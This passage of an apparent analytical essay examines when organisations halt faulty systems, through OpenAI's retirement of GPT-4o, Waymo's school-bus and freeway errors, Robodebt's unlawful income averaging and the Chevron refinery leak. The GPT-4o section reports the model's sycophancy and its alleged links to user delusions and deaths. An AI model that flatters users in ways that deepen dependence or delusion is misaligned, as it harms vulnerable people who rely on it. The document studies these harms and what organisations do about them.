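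The 0.1% figure makes the retirement sound less disruptive than it was. It could still amount to hundreds of thousands of people, and it is a share of all users, including free users, who could not choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty paid, it would be 2% of those who could choose the model. Paying users also had to select it from a submenu for each new chat. OpenAI's own restrictions had reduced the usage figure that it then gave as a reason for the retirement.

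More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the decision, but this time OpenAI went ahead. The "plenty of notice" was 15 days. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, although Wu notes that the newest fixed version there dated from November 2024. OpenAI had removed the later versions by 17 February.

### What people lost and what they risked

In the Knight example, halting a system mainly meant losing business. With GPT-4o, it also meant distressing people who felt they were losing a friend. That distress grows the longer the model stays on, because more people become attached to it and existing attachments deepen. GPT-4o's warmth was behind both the attachments and much of the alleged harm. A company that waits for firm proof of harm before withdrawing such a model will therefore cause more distress when it does.

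Some of the backlash depends on how the company withdraws the model. Lai found that 52% of posts describing the August change with words such as "forced" or "imposed" included demands for rights or a say in the decision, compared with 15% of posts with little or no language about lost choice. Only 31 posts were in the first group, so the difference is uncertain. Expressions of grief were about equally common in both groups. Advance notice and a choice of models might therefore have calmed the protest without doing much for people who were grieving.

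It is hard to say exactly what those people lost. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran GPT-4o and two later models through 14 scripted emotional conversations of ten messages each, five times per model, and scored the 2,100 answers with their own automated tool. GPT-4o averaged 8.73 out of 10 for empathy and GPT-5-mini 8.83, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis. In the early exchanges of a conversation with a minor who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for this, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. But GPT-5-mini was more likely to give advice that should come from a professional. Ten scripted messages can't reproduce a year of familiarity, so users may well have lost something that the test could not measure.

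The strongest claims for GPT-4o are that it saved lives. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist with an AI persona, feared that removing the model could lead to suicides. The case against it rests on the deaths alleged in the lawsuits and about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions compiled by the Human Line Project, a support group. Most of those cases involve GPT-4o, but this doesn't show that it was more dangerous than other models, because as the default it would account for most cases anyway. Neither side has a rate of harm or benefit, and it is difficult to establish what the model caused in any single case.

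The evidence still favours withdrawal. A newer model and reasonable notice could replace or soften part of what users lost, whereas deaths are irreversible. Some of the people at risk were children or were losing touch with reality, so they were badly placed to judge the danger themselves. Altman said in October 2025 that the model was causing some users "harm that they really didn't want", and it stayed available to paying adults for more than three months afterwards.

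OpenAI had a less painful option in April 2025. It could have reverted to a version of GPT-4o older than GG, if that version was less sycophantic, as Altman's remark about the last couple of updates suggests. GG had been out for only about a month. The model would have been somewhat worse at maths, science and coding, but users would have kept GPT-4o.

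## Waymo's school bus and freeway errors and the choice to repair while running

Since September 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses and into freeway construction zones. Waymo took the cars off freeways but refused to keep them off Austin's roads at school bus times. The strongest argument for leaving the cars running while Waymo repairs them is that many passengers would otherwise travel with human drivers, who crash more often. GPT-4o's users, by contrast, could move to newer models when OpenAI withdrew it.

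### Nineteen passes in Austin

Drivers in Texas and Georgia must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a sign on the side of the bus, is extended. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, close to children getting off. After the press reported the incident, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. In NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), officials reasoned that there had probably been earlier cases because the cars were covering about two million miles a week.

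The news from Atlanta prompted the Austin school district to review footage from its bus cameras. Its drivers had reported nothing, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The cameras had recorded 12 illegal passes by October. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reported that on 29 October the district asked Waymo to fix the problem and pay $2,100 in outstanding fines.

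Waymo's engineers found a cause that month, which the company described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had long included features to stop them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release of 20 August, in wide use by mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software then sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on. On 30 October a Waymo safety committee decided to send out a fix ahead of the usual schedule, and it reached the cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. Returning to the software used before 20 August might have been quicker, but Waymo's report does not mention that option.

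On 5 November, the day the rollout began, Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place. Its cars passed school buses five more times within about two weeks. In one case, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Some of these cars may not yet have received the fix, which would mean Waymo was running cars with a known fault at school bus times.

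The district's lawyers wrote again on 20 November. In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), they counted 19 passes since the school year began, or 1.5 a week. They demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee that the cars would obey the law.

Waymo "respectfully declined to stop operating" and disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk, the district's police chief said in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). Waymo believed that its updated cars were better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district could fine Waymo but could only ask it to stop operating. NHTSA did not order it to stop. In the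 email *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had stopped during the requested hours or planned to, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025).

Waymo decided on 2 December to issue a recall, after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses. The recall covered 3,067 cars but took none off the road. All of them already had the new software, so the recall formally recorded a repair Waymo had finished two weeks earlier.

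### Passes after the repair

The passes continued. CBS News reported that Austin had issued its 20th citation by 1 December, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reported that the district's count had reached about two dozen by January.

One of the January passes had a different immediate cause from the one Waymo had repaired. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot enforce changes. On 12 January a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading children. A remote worker in Michigan, prompted by the car to say whether this was a school bus with active signals, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. Five human drivers passed the same bus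 during that stop. Another Waymo car passed an Austin bus on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished the repair. Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

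Although most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the repair, the weekly rate may have fallen. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete, and nearly a year has passed since. If 40% of the incidents fell in those nine weeks and 60% in the following fifty, the weekly rate dropped by nearly three-quarters. The drop would be smaller if some of the earlier incidents happened before September, and Austin's count begins in August. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) pointed out that NHTSA has not published the total, so outsiders cannot calculate the real change.

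### Three rounds on the freeways

Waymo was much more willing to restrict its cars on freeways. It gives its account of the spring of 2026 in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, until it had found and dealt with the causes. It began installing new software on 16 June and began returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

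The errors recurred when three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", as Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo responded that the Highway 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries.

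California's order applied only in that state, but Waymo paused freeway driving nationwide. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where the company had used freeways: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Service on city streets continued. California's order will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The order was still in force in mid-November.

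Cruise, the driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, also waited for California to act before pausing nationally. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise kept its cars on the road. On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise paused all its driverless service across the country. Waymo's pause covered only freeways, and Waymo restricted its cars in May without waiting for an order.

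Waymo acted fastest on flooding. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars encountered a flooded stretch of road that it could not cross. Waymo limited when its cars could run in bad weather the same day, although the permanent repair was still in development when NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall. These limits left most of the service running. The Austin school district had asked Waymo to suspend service for more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours, which may be why Waymo refused.

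### Are the cars safer?

In September 2026 Waymo published an analysis comparing its cars' crashes over 271 million driverless miles with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo's cars had 841 fewer crashes that caused injuries, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). These figures imply about 1,026 such crashes for human drivers and 185 for Waymo. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports a wider gap for pedestrians and cyclists.

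The figure for human drivers is the weak point, because it is an estimate by a company with an interest in the answer. A fair estimate has to match the kinds of road that Waymo uses and allow for minor crashes that people never report. But even if the estimate were twice the true figure, Waymo's cars would still have had 64% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

An outside study also favours Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, examined about 50 million miles and found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, at 1.28 per million miles compared with 4.06 (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, was sceptical because crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo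 Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identified Austin as an exception. Even so, there is good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer overall, and permanently shutting down the whole fleet would probably lead to more injuries.

### What an average leaves out

The district wanted the cars off the road only at the times when they kept making one particular mistake, and a fleet-wide average contains almost no information about that mistake.

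The 82% reduction would barely change even if Waymo's cars were a serious danger to schoolchildren. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 takes a car past a stopped school bus, and that Waymo's cars are ten times as dangerous as human drivers on those miles. If they kept their present record everywhere else, the reduction would be 81.9%. The average is also a poor guide to safety in freeway construction zones. Waymo used freeways in only some of its cities, so most of the 271 million miles were probably on ordinary streets.

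Human drivers are also bad at stopping for school buses, so Waymo's cars are best compared with them on that task. Austin's school district has a little over 7,000 illegal passes, apparently per school year, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. At 1.5 a week, Waymo's cars would make about 54 of these in a 36-week school year, or 0.8%. Waymo had only about 3,000 cars nationwide, so its share of Austin's traffic was probably well below 0.8%. If so, its cars were illegally passing buses more often per car than human drivers were, at least before the repair. Waymo's safety board had data on how often human drivers pass buses, but the company gave no figures in its recall report.

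The cars also share their software, so when one makes a mistake, others are likely to make it in the same place. That is presumably why five cars entered construction zones in Phoenix on one day and seven did in the Bay Area on another.

### Restricting the cars by place and hour

A restriction prevents some of the cars' mistakes but moves some travel to human drivers. It reduces injuries overall when

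*n* × *q* > *m* × *b*

where *n* is the number of passes it prevents each week, *q* is the chance that a pass injures someone, *m* is the distance that moves to human drivers each week, in millions of miles, and *b* is the number of extra injury crashes per million miles when people drive. Waymo's figures put *b* at 841 ÷ 271, or about 3.1.

Waymo's mileage in Austin during the hours school buses run isn't public, so the table uses an assumed figure of 50,000 miles a week. Its other assumptions are that either restriction would prevent all 1.5 passes a week and that the narrower one would remove a twentieth of the miles.

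| Restriction | Miles moved to human drivers each week | Extra injury crashes each week | Break-even chance that a pass injures someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All driving at bus times | 50,000 | 0.155 | 1 in 10 |
| Only streets with bus stops, at bus times | 2,500 | 0.008 | about 1 in 200 |

On these figures, Waymo had a reasonable case against the district's demand. The full restriction would have led to an extra injury crash every six or seven weeks, and none of the 19 passes had hurt anyone. If far fewer than one in ten passes injure someone, the restriction would have caused more injuries than it prevented.

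But the calculation counts all injuries equally. Many injury crashes are minor, while a car that hits a child crossing the road may kill them. If such a collision is 100 times as bad as the average injury crash, the full restriction is worthwhile when more than one pass in 1,000 hits a child. The table also overstates the harm from restricting the cars, because some passengers would walk, take a bus or travel later, and nobody would need to replace the miles that Waymo's cars drive empty.

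The narrower restriction, keeping the cars off streets with bus stops at bus times, is much easier to justify because it removes most of the danger with a small part of the disruption. It would have required the district to share its bus routes and Waymo to steer its cars around them. Waymo therefore had an option besides accepting or refusing eight hours a day off the road. Its general safety record was a good argument against the broad demand, but a weak one against the narrower restriction.

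When Waymo keeps its cars off freeways, many passengers can still ride in them on slower streets, so part of the travel stays with the safer driver. These trips take longer and involve more junctions and pedestrians, which adds risk. The added risk is probably modest, and the restriction keeps the cars away from road workers at freeway speeds.

### Why each error looks temporary

A company that has found a bug and scheduled a repair expects the danger to last only a few weeks, so stopping the system looks excessive. When the next error has a new cause, the company can reason the same way again.

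| Repair | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| School bus software | 5 to 17 November 2025 | More passes in Austin, including on 12 January and 25 March 2026 |
| Better response to freeway closures | From 20 April 2026 | Seven cars entered Bay Area construction lanes on 18 May |
| Freeway construction software | 16 to 29 June 2026 | Three cars entered a closure near Burlingame, and California barred Waymo from freeways |

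Suppose each repair takes *w* weeks and has a chance *r* of working, and the company tries again after each failure. The fault then lasts *w* / *r* weeks on average. A company that is sure its repair will work expects *w* weeks of harm, but if the chance is really one in four, the harm will last four times as long on average. The longer the harm is likely to last, the lower the halting threshold from the Knight example should be.

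The best guide to *r* is how earlier repairs turned out, as long as the company counts failures by situation rather than by cause. Waymo's engineers treat a prediction error and a remote worker's wrong answer as separate problems, and fixing the first does nothing about the second, but either can cause a car not to stop for a child getting off a bus. After the January pass, Waymo could truthfully say it had fixed the original bug, but it had less reason to expect the passes to end soon.

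### What should count as proof of a repair

The best test of a software fix is how often the cars still make the mistake, whatever the cause, per encounter with a stopped school bus. Finding a plausible cause and installing new software doesn't show that they have stopped making it. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the regulator asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. It also asked when Waymo had changed the software, whether it had withdrawn the old version, and what could lead it to ground its cars.

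Austin's figures give an idea of how long a test takes, even without the number of encounters. If passes happen at random and average 1.5 a week, the chance of seeing none in *t* weeks is *e*^(−1.5*t*), which falls to 5% after two weeks. Two weeks of term without a pass would therefore be good evidence that the repair had some effect. Showing that it had prevented at least 90% of passes would take 20 weeks without one, because the test would have to rule out a rate as low as 0.15 a week.

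At first, Austin did not go two weeks without another school bus pass. The count rose by about five between 20 November and mid-January, a period with roughly five weeks of term once holidays are excluded. Without the repair, the fleet would have been expected to make seven or eight passes in that time, with about a one-in-four chance of making five or fewer. The repair had therefore not ended the passes by January, and the local record was not enough to establish that it had reduced them.

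Waymo's later record is better. Late March to early November contains about 20 weeks of term, so a period with no passes in Austin would just meet the 90% test. But Waymo is counting citations, which can be issued only for passes that someone notices. Austin found 12 passes in October only because staff went back through the footage. Education Week (2026) reported that the Los Angeles district had no documented traffic violations around its buses, which could mean that Waymo's cars drive safely around buses there or that nobody has checked. The company should be able to settle this by publishing how many stopped buses its cars have met and how many they have passed.

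Counting errors on the road is too slow a way to test a repair for freeway construction zones, because the known errors came in clusters weeks or months apart. Waymo returned its cars to freeways nine days after it began installing the June software. The cars then ran for more than four months before California imposed its bar, and a long period without known errors might have seemed to prove that the repair had worked. A stronger test would put many cars through many different closures, in simulation, on closed tracks, and on real freeways with a trained driver ready to take over.

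Trained drivers would also have helped in Austin. Waymo couldn't learn how its repaired cars behaved around school buses if it kept them all off the road at bus times, but running them without drivers exposed children to the risk that the repair had failed. With a driver ready to brake, Waymo could have gathered the evidence with much less risk and returned the cars to normal service once they passed a test agreed in advance. California now requires Waymo to show that its corrections work before its cars return to freeways. In Austin, the cars stayed on the road while the school district had to keep showing that the corrections weren't working.

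## Robodebt and savings that had already been counted

The Australian government justified Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits, mostly on financial grounds, whereas Waymo could defend keeping its cars on the road with evidence that they injured fewer people than human drivers did. The government had included the savings in its budget before the scheme was fully running. From 2015 to 2019, it used Robodebt to pursue hundreds of thousands of people for debts, using a calculation that its own lawyers had questioned in 2014. Robodebt was rule-based automation with no machine learning, and its arithmetic was simple enough to check by hand.

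The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare law and policy. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported on both departments in July 2023. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of the Commission's report, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet has released a summary of most of the chapters. Amounts below are in Australian dollars.

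### Half a year without pay

Human Services had for years compared the income that welfare recipients declared with what their employers told the tax office. Officers followed up about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. Robodebt extended this to 866,857 discrepancies from three tax years and took most officers out of the process. The department wrote to each recipient, telling them to explain the discrepancy online. If the recipient didn't reply, or simply confirmed the total, the software spread the pay evenly across the fortnights in the period the employer had reported, often the whole year. It then raised a debt for any benefit paid above what someone with that even income could claim.

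Australian law bases these benefits on what a person actually earns each fortnight. Suppose a woman has no work from July to December and claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight. In January she finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. For simplicity, suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100.

| Half of the tax year | Actual pay per fortnight | Averaged pay per fortnight | Benefit she received | Benefit due on averaged pay |
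|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December | $0 | $1,000 | $500 | $50 |
| January to June | $2,000 | $1,000 | None | Not claimed |

She declared everything correctly and owes nothing. Averaging makes it look as if she received $450 too much in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of $5,850. Robodebt could add a 10% penalty, which would bring her bill to $6,435.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone with steady pay, and officers had occasionally used it before, usually with the recipient's agreement. An expert witness to the Royal Commission pointed out in Austaxpolicy that it fails for casual workers and for students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year. When Human Services tested the method in 2014, just over 95% of the averaged debts differed from the amounts that staff worked out by hand.

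By late January 2017 the online system had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with, although the department defended averaging as a last resort, used only after people had a chance to correct the figures. About 60% of the people in its 2015 pilot never responded. Many letters concerned income from years earlier, and some went to old addresses.

### Warnings from 2014 to 2019

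Lawyers at Social Services gave the first warning in November 2014, advising that averaging did not fit the legislation. According to LSJ, there is no evidence that their department passed this advice on to Human Services at the time, but the department objected repeatedly in January and February 2015. Human Services responded by removing the words "averaging" and "smoothing" from its draft. Scott Morrison, the social services minister, still received a brief in February saying that the law would have to change. Cabinet ministers approved the proposal they received in March, which said that no legislation was necessary and that the way of assessing income would stay the same.

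Front-line staff noticed the problem when they had to work with the results. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at Human Services, worried in 2015 that the process did not gather enough information to calculate a debt properly. In early 2016 she told her supervisor, an internal help desk and more senior managers. In January 2017 she wrote to Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department, who in the Royal Commission's view failed to engage with her concerns. The same day, Campbell told staff by email that the department had not changed how it assessed income.

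In September 2016 Human Services went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. Over December and January, newspapers and social media reported many demonstrably wrong debts and a young man's suicide. Alan Tudge, the human services minister, made the system easier to use and had staff check each case before any averaging. He also used information about individual recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the Royal Commission called an abuse of power. His department never questioned averaging itself, though its acting head asked for legal advice on it in January. The Royal Commission found that Campbell told officials to stop preparing the advice.

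The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, began an inquiry that month. Social Services gave him a new in-house opinion that allowed averaging as a last resort, and held back the one from 2014. When he pressed for earlier advice, the department sent both opinions and falsely said that Human Services had changed the process in between. His report in April 2017 found many technical faults but concluded that the scheme's rules matched the law. Ministers and officials then cited the report in response to critics.

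The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, began overturning debts calculated by averaging in 2016. In March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt and told Human Services to use actual salary records. The department's lawyers found no legal error in his decision and did not appeal, though an appeal could have settled the question. Human Services corrected the debt in that case but kept averaging for everyone else, saying that other tribunal members had reasoned differently. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so few recipients knew of the ruling.

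Three more opinions followed. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz advised Social Services in a draft opinion that the law did not permit averaging. The department paid the bill and never had the draft finalised. In March 2019 government lawyers advised Human Services that a recipient who was suing over an averaged debt had good prospects, and recommended asking the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. Preparing the request took five months. In an opinion received on 24 September, the Solicitor-General rejected the use of averaging without other evidence. The minister learned of the opinion five weeks later, and on 19 November he announced that the government would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone.

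That announcement restricted only part of the scheme, and the rest ran until June 2020. The government could have imposed the same restriction in 2017. It came close that year, when it suspended averaging from February to August for people who had received a letter but not finished their review.

### What the budget could see

In May 2015 the government announced that the package containing Robodebt would save $1.7 billion over five years. It later extended the scheme to five more tax years and added the expected proceeds to its plan for balancing the budget, but the eventual figures were very different from these forecasts.

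| 2014–15 to 2021–22 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Savings in the budget | $4.772 billion |
| Savings the scheme is estimated to have delivered | $406 million |
| Cost of running, suspending and winding back the scheme | $971 million |
| Net cost to the government | $565 million |

Once the savings were in the budget, halting Robodebt meant announcing a gap of up to several billion dollars. A minister who wanted to stop it would presumably have had to ask colleagues to cover that gap. Tudge believed that Cabinet's decision bound him to carry out the scheme, though the Royal Commission thought he could have investigated the problems and raised them with a more senior minister. The Commission found that the focus on savings within the department meant that "it was never an option to stop".

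There was no comparable figure for the harm. People spent weeks looking for old payslips, gave up tax refunds and paid money they did not owe. Two mothers told the Royal Commission about sons who had died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme, and the Commission was confident there had been other such deaths. By July 2017 Tudge knew of at least two suicides in which relatives had named the scheme as a factor. Neither department responded by reviewing whether the debts were sound.

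The fault even looked like success in the accounts. If the woman in the example had paid her $6,435, the money would have counted towards the target. An error that cost the department money would have shown up as a shortfall and given somebody a reason to look for it.

In the Knight example, halting was worthwhile when the chance of a lasting fault exceeded the cost of halting divided by the harm from waiting. Robodebt's budget overstated the cost of halting and included almost none of the harm. If an organisation counts less harm from waiting than the cost of halting, that ratio is above 100%, and the organisation will keep the system on even when it is certain of the fault.

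The inflated savings estimate could have been corrected. By 2017 the online system had failed so badly that Human Services had to hire large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries, and it was becoming clear that the scheme would never reach its target. Stopping the scheme would therefore have cost much less than the budget implied, though it would still have cost something because the scheme did recover some genuine overpayments. But admitting this meant announcing the shortfall in savings, which was the reason for not stopping the scheme.

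The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that budget submissions include any legal advice on whether a measure needs new legislation, and that departments document the assumptions behind expected savings. Both changes would make it harder to book savings from an unlawful scheme. None of the 57 recommendations covers what should happen to savings already in the budget when evidence undermines the case for the scheme meant to produce them. A rule letting departments suspend a doubtful scheme without finding the money elsewhere would address that more directly, but it might tempt them to promise savings carelessly.

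### Escalation of commitment

Another explanation from psychology for why organisations persist with failures is escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put into it. Barry Staw tested it in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), in which 240 business students played an executive at a struggling company. Half chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research, and the other half learned that someone else had already chosen. Everyone then read how the chosen division had done over the next five years and divided another $20 million between the two.

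Students who had made the first choice themselves, and saw it go badly, gave the division about $13 million on average. Those who had inherited the same bad result gave about $9.4 million, and students who read that the division had done well gave slightly less. Staw concluded that people spend more to justify their own earlier decisions. Giving extra money to a struggling division isn't always a mistake, but the first two groups had the same information, so the gap between them is hard to explain in any other way.

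Later tests looked at money already spent and at real organisations. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people whether they would spend a company's last $1 million of research money on a plane that was already worse than a competitor's. When the company had already spent $9 million on the plane, 85% said yes, compared with 17% when it had spent nothing. In *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997), Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that banks were more willing to admit that loans had gone bad after their senior managers changed. That fits the theory, but new managers also benefit from declaring losses early, while they can still blame their predecessors.

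Escalation of commitment can't explain why Robodebt began, but it fits the government's behaviour in early 2017 much better. When the first legal advice arrived in 2014, the government had spent almost nothing on the scheme and had no past decision to justify. By early 2017, ministers and senior officials had defended it in public, and they defended it more strongly when the bad news came.

The theory also predicts that newcomers will be more willing to stop a faulty system, but Robodebt fits this prediction poorly. Michael Keenan became human services minister in December 2017 and six months later approved travel bans for people with unpaid debts, writing "We can go harder with this measure." Renée Leon took over from Campbell in September 2017 and had no part in creating the scheme. She did ask "Did we make an error?" about one of Carney's decisions, but her chief lawyer told her that the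 department had not, and averaging continued for another 20 months.

Leon's case is an imperfect test, because the lawyer gave her a confident answer that the Royal Commission found had no reasonable basis. The Commission also thought that candid advice in 2018 would have raised the question of why the lawyer had not given it in 2017. This resembles what Staw described, except that the person is protecting a past silence rather than a past investment. But Leon had the government lawyers' advice from March 2019, and progress was still slow. The Commission did not think she was acting in bad faith and suspected that a culture of withholding bad news was partly to blame.

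The scheme survived its critics in large part through concealment. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) investigated six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled Social Services while the departments were preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, including Campbell, Morrison and the chief lawyer, of corrupt conduct.

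But the legal problem was hardly a secret. The barrister Peter Hanks explained it at a conference in July 2017, and Campbell received a summary by email that evening. Carney published an article on it in April 2018. The savings also provided a motive for concealment.

Plain incentives therefore explain the most. They existed from the start, applied to newcomers as much as to the scheme's creators, and account for both the haste in 2015 and the lack of curiosity afterwards. Escalation probably made things worse from 2017, when stopping would have embarrassed people who had vouched for the scheme, but its effect is hard to separate from ordinary fear of blame, since both lead officials to defend old decisions. Sunk cost in the strict sense seems to have mattered least, because the government was much more concerned with collecting the money it had promised than with justifying the money it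 had spent.

### Repair and abandonment

Johnson and colleagues define abandonment as a decision to stop designing, developing or using an algorithm because of its harms, whereas repair tries to improve an algorithm that stays in use. To find their 40 cases, they searched three databases of AI incidents, consulted activists and academics, and looked specifically for examples outside the United States and Europe. They built a timeline for each case from public documents and compared the timelines until they found no new patterns.

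Most campaigns went through some version of six phases, often out of order or more than once. Someone discovers the system or its harm, critics gather evidence, they publicise it, and the owner responds. The owner or a higher authority then decides what to do. If they abandon the system, the last phase is winding it down and dealing with past harm. The pressure usually comes from the people affected and their allies, who cannot make the decision themselves.

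Organisations disabled systems sooner when the users were customers who could see what the algorithm was doing and refuse to use it. Systems lasted longer when organisations used them on people who might not know they existed, or when other processes depended on them. Both were true of Robodebt. Its letters didn't explain the calculation, and Human Services couldn't review so many cases by hand.

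Johnson and colleagues also found that publicity often forced a decision, as in Oregon, where officials halted a child-welfare tool two weeks after a news story. Publicity was not enough to stop Robodebt, which lasted almost three years after the press began covering it. One possible reason is that Oregon had less money at stake. Johnson and colleagues suspect that financial projections affect these decisions, but they relied on public sources, which seldom reveal such projections. Robodebt's projections are known only because a Royal Commission could demand the documents.

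The government spent most of those three years trying to repair the scheme. It renamed it twice, improved the website and put staff back into the process. But it still used averaging in between 52% and 66% of its debt calculations in the financial years from 2017–18 to 2019–20. The lawyers' 2014 objection applied to the last version as much as to the first. Such repairs can prolong a faulty system because they give its owner something to announce whenever critics complain.

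Litigation finally ended averaging, and it also accounts for 41 of the 241 stops in Perez's count. When Madeleine Masterton sued in February 2019, Human Services recalculated her debt within days and later reduced it to zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. Deanna Amato sued in June. After receiving the Solicitor-General's opinion, the government settled her case in November and accepted a court declaration that averaged income could not establish a debt.

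Johnson and colleagues found that most owners of abandoned algorithms never revisit the decisions those algorithms made. Australia revisited its Robodebt decisions under pressure from a class action. In 2020 the government agreed to refund $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. It settled the class action that November, on the day the trial was due to start, and group members received about $112 million in 2022.

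Their lawyers appealed against that settlement in 2024, after the Royal Commission had revealed how much officials knew. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million, bringing total compensation to $587 million, according to Information Age. The Federal Court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. The New Daily (2026) reported that about 125,000 people had registered for a share, an average of $3,800 each. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the fixed payments should go out between October 2026 and March 2027. People who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

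## The Chevron Richmond refinery fire and staff who may stop but ask first

The compliance officer who warned her managers about Robodebt had no power to halt it, but Chevron's policy allowed any employee at its oil refinery in Richmond, California, to stop unsafe work. On 6 August 2012 a pipe there leaked hot, flammable oil for more than two and a half hours while staff tried to find the hole. Some recommended shutting the unit down, but nobody ordered a shutdown until just before the pipe burst. No AI was involved, but federal investigators interviewed the people at the scene, so there is unusually good evidence of why someone who is allowed to stop a system asks first.

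### A leak of forty drips a minute

The timeline comes from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015). At about 3:50 p.m. an operator on a routine round found a puddle 18 inches across that had leaked from an insulated pipe 14 feet up. The pipe carried light gas oil at close to 640°F, about the temperature at which the oil ignites without a spark. No valve could isolate the pipe from the rest of the process, so stopping the leak completely meant shutting down the whole crude unit, which does the refinery's first stage of processing.

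The operator's supervisor and the shift team leader counted about 40 drips a minute. They thought the leak was serious but too small to justify a shutdown, and called the refinery's fire department. Two inspectors then told the group that corrosion was thinning the pipe, but that recent measurements showed enough metal to last until 2016. The group concluded that something local, such as rubbing against a support, had probably caused the leak. A contractor might be able to fix such a leak with a clamp while the unit ran.

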